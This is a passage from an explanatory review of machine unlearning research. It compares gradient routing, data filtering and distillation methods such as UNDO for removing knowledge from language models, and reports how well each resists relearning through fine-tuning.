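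Training GRAM takes no more compute than training an ordinary model. Filtering needs a separate run for each combination of subjects, so it took five times as much compute here. A simpler alternative, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds each subject as a detachable part with LoRA, did about as well in this test. Unlike GRAM, though, it performed worse when several of these parts were active together.

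In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and fine-tuning recovered less of the removed knowledge in the larger models. The test's design partly explains that trend, because the amount of fine-tuning text stayed fixed while the training data grew. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

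### When labels are missing

All of these methods require labels for the text to be restricted, and nobody can label a whole training corpus perfectly. With filtering, the model trains normally on every document that the classifier misses. Gradient routing is less affected by missed labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once training on labelled text has created useful neurons in the reserved region, those neurons also respond to similar unlabelled text. They reduce the error on that text, so the other weights learn less from it.

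In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the forget set's knowledge still leaks into the weights that are kept. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. The share was larger in smaller models.

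Roland and colleagues went further and removed half of all labels. In models with 400 million weights, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96, against 0.99 with filtering). When labels are poor, training on unwanted text and then deleting what the model learned from it can therefore work better than trying to filter the text out.

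Real classifiers tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as those describing a hazardous method in unusual terms, rather than a random half. Absorption might fail for exactly those documents, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment partly answers it, because its labels came from a real classifier and selective gradient masking still produced more forgetting than either filter.

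### Copying the behaviour into different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) kept a model's behaviour the same and changed the weights that produce it.

They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the loss. If the oracle gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the imitator gives it *qᵢ*, this is

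*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …,

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. The loss fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now handled Korean as badly as a model that had never seen any. They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

All three models now gave nearly the same answers, but when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division as the forget set.

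This is close to a best case for unlearning that trains on outputs, because real developers have no oracle to imitate. The knowledge was still easy to recover, even though the training could change weights throughout the network. Changing many layers is therefore not enough if the training starts from the old weights and optimizes only for the right outputs.

Replacing the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model also works. Lee and colleagues unlearned the bilingual model with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU, then trained a new model to imitate the result. In each case, the copy relearned much more slowly than the original, and sometimes almost as slowly as a filtered model. RMU's narrow edit can therefore be a starting point for robust removal, because the new model copies the unlearned model's outputs but not its weights. The quality of the copy still depends on the model it imitates.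 On arithmetic, RMU left more of the unwanted skill than MaxEnt (6.8% accuracy against 1.3%) and less of the wanted skill (62% against 80%), and its copy was less robust.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned weights *θ* with

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. With *α* = 0 nothing changes, and with *α* and *β* both at 1 only noise is left. They set *β* to 0.1, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. For example, with *α* = 0.6, a weight of 0.80 and a noise value of 0.50 give

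0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35.

More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. On the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. UNDO moves every weight, so its success fits both the distance account and the idea that it breaks up stored knowledge.

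### Editing a model that already exists

An ordinary trained model has no reserved weights, so a developer has to find the right weights after training, which is much harder than choosing them beforehand. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers deleted the neurons responsible for it, and suggest that the researchers may not have found all of those neurons. GRAM's results agree with this, since deletion failed to the extent that other weights had learned the same thing.

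None of these experiments confined knowledge of a subject to a single layer, so they can't show whether an ordinary edit should change one layer or many. They do suggest that the number of layers matters less than how much the edited weights can still do. An edit to every layer can still leave much of the unwanted ability in the weights, as the imitation of the oracle did.

Reserving weights also requires the developer to choose the subjects before training. A developer can do that for virology, but not for a person who asks for deletion two years later. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) proposes sorting the training data into clusters by meaning and using gradient routing with separate blocks of weights, so that one request would disturb less of the model's other knowledge. Of the methods in this section, only distillation currently starts from a finished model. Even at 60% of the compute needed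 for retraining, it is excessive for a single request, which LUNAR can handle with almost no compute. Distillation makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and can unlearn first.

It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to large models. GRAM's scaling runs reached 5 billion weights, but the other models trained with reserved weights or modules had fewer than a billion. Most of the measurements are of how well a model predicts text, and Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP's questions to give meaningful results. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the instruction tuning that turns a trained model into a chatbot. If that tuning teaches the shared weights to do what the deleted module did, the knowledge will have spread again.
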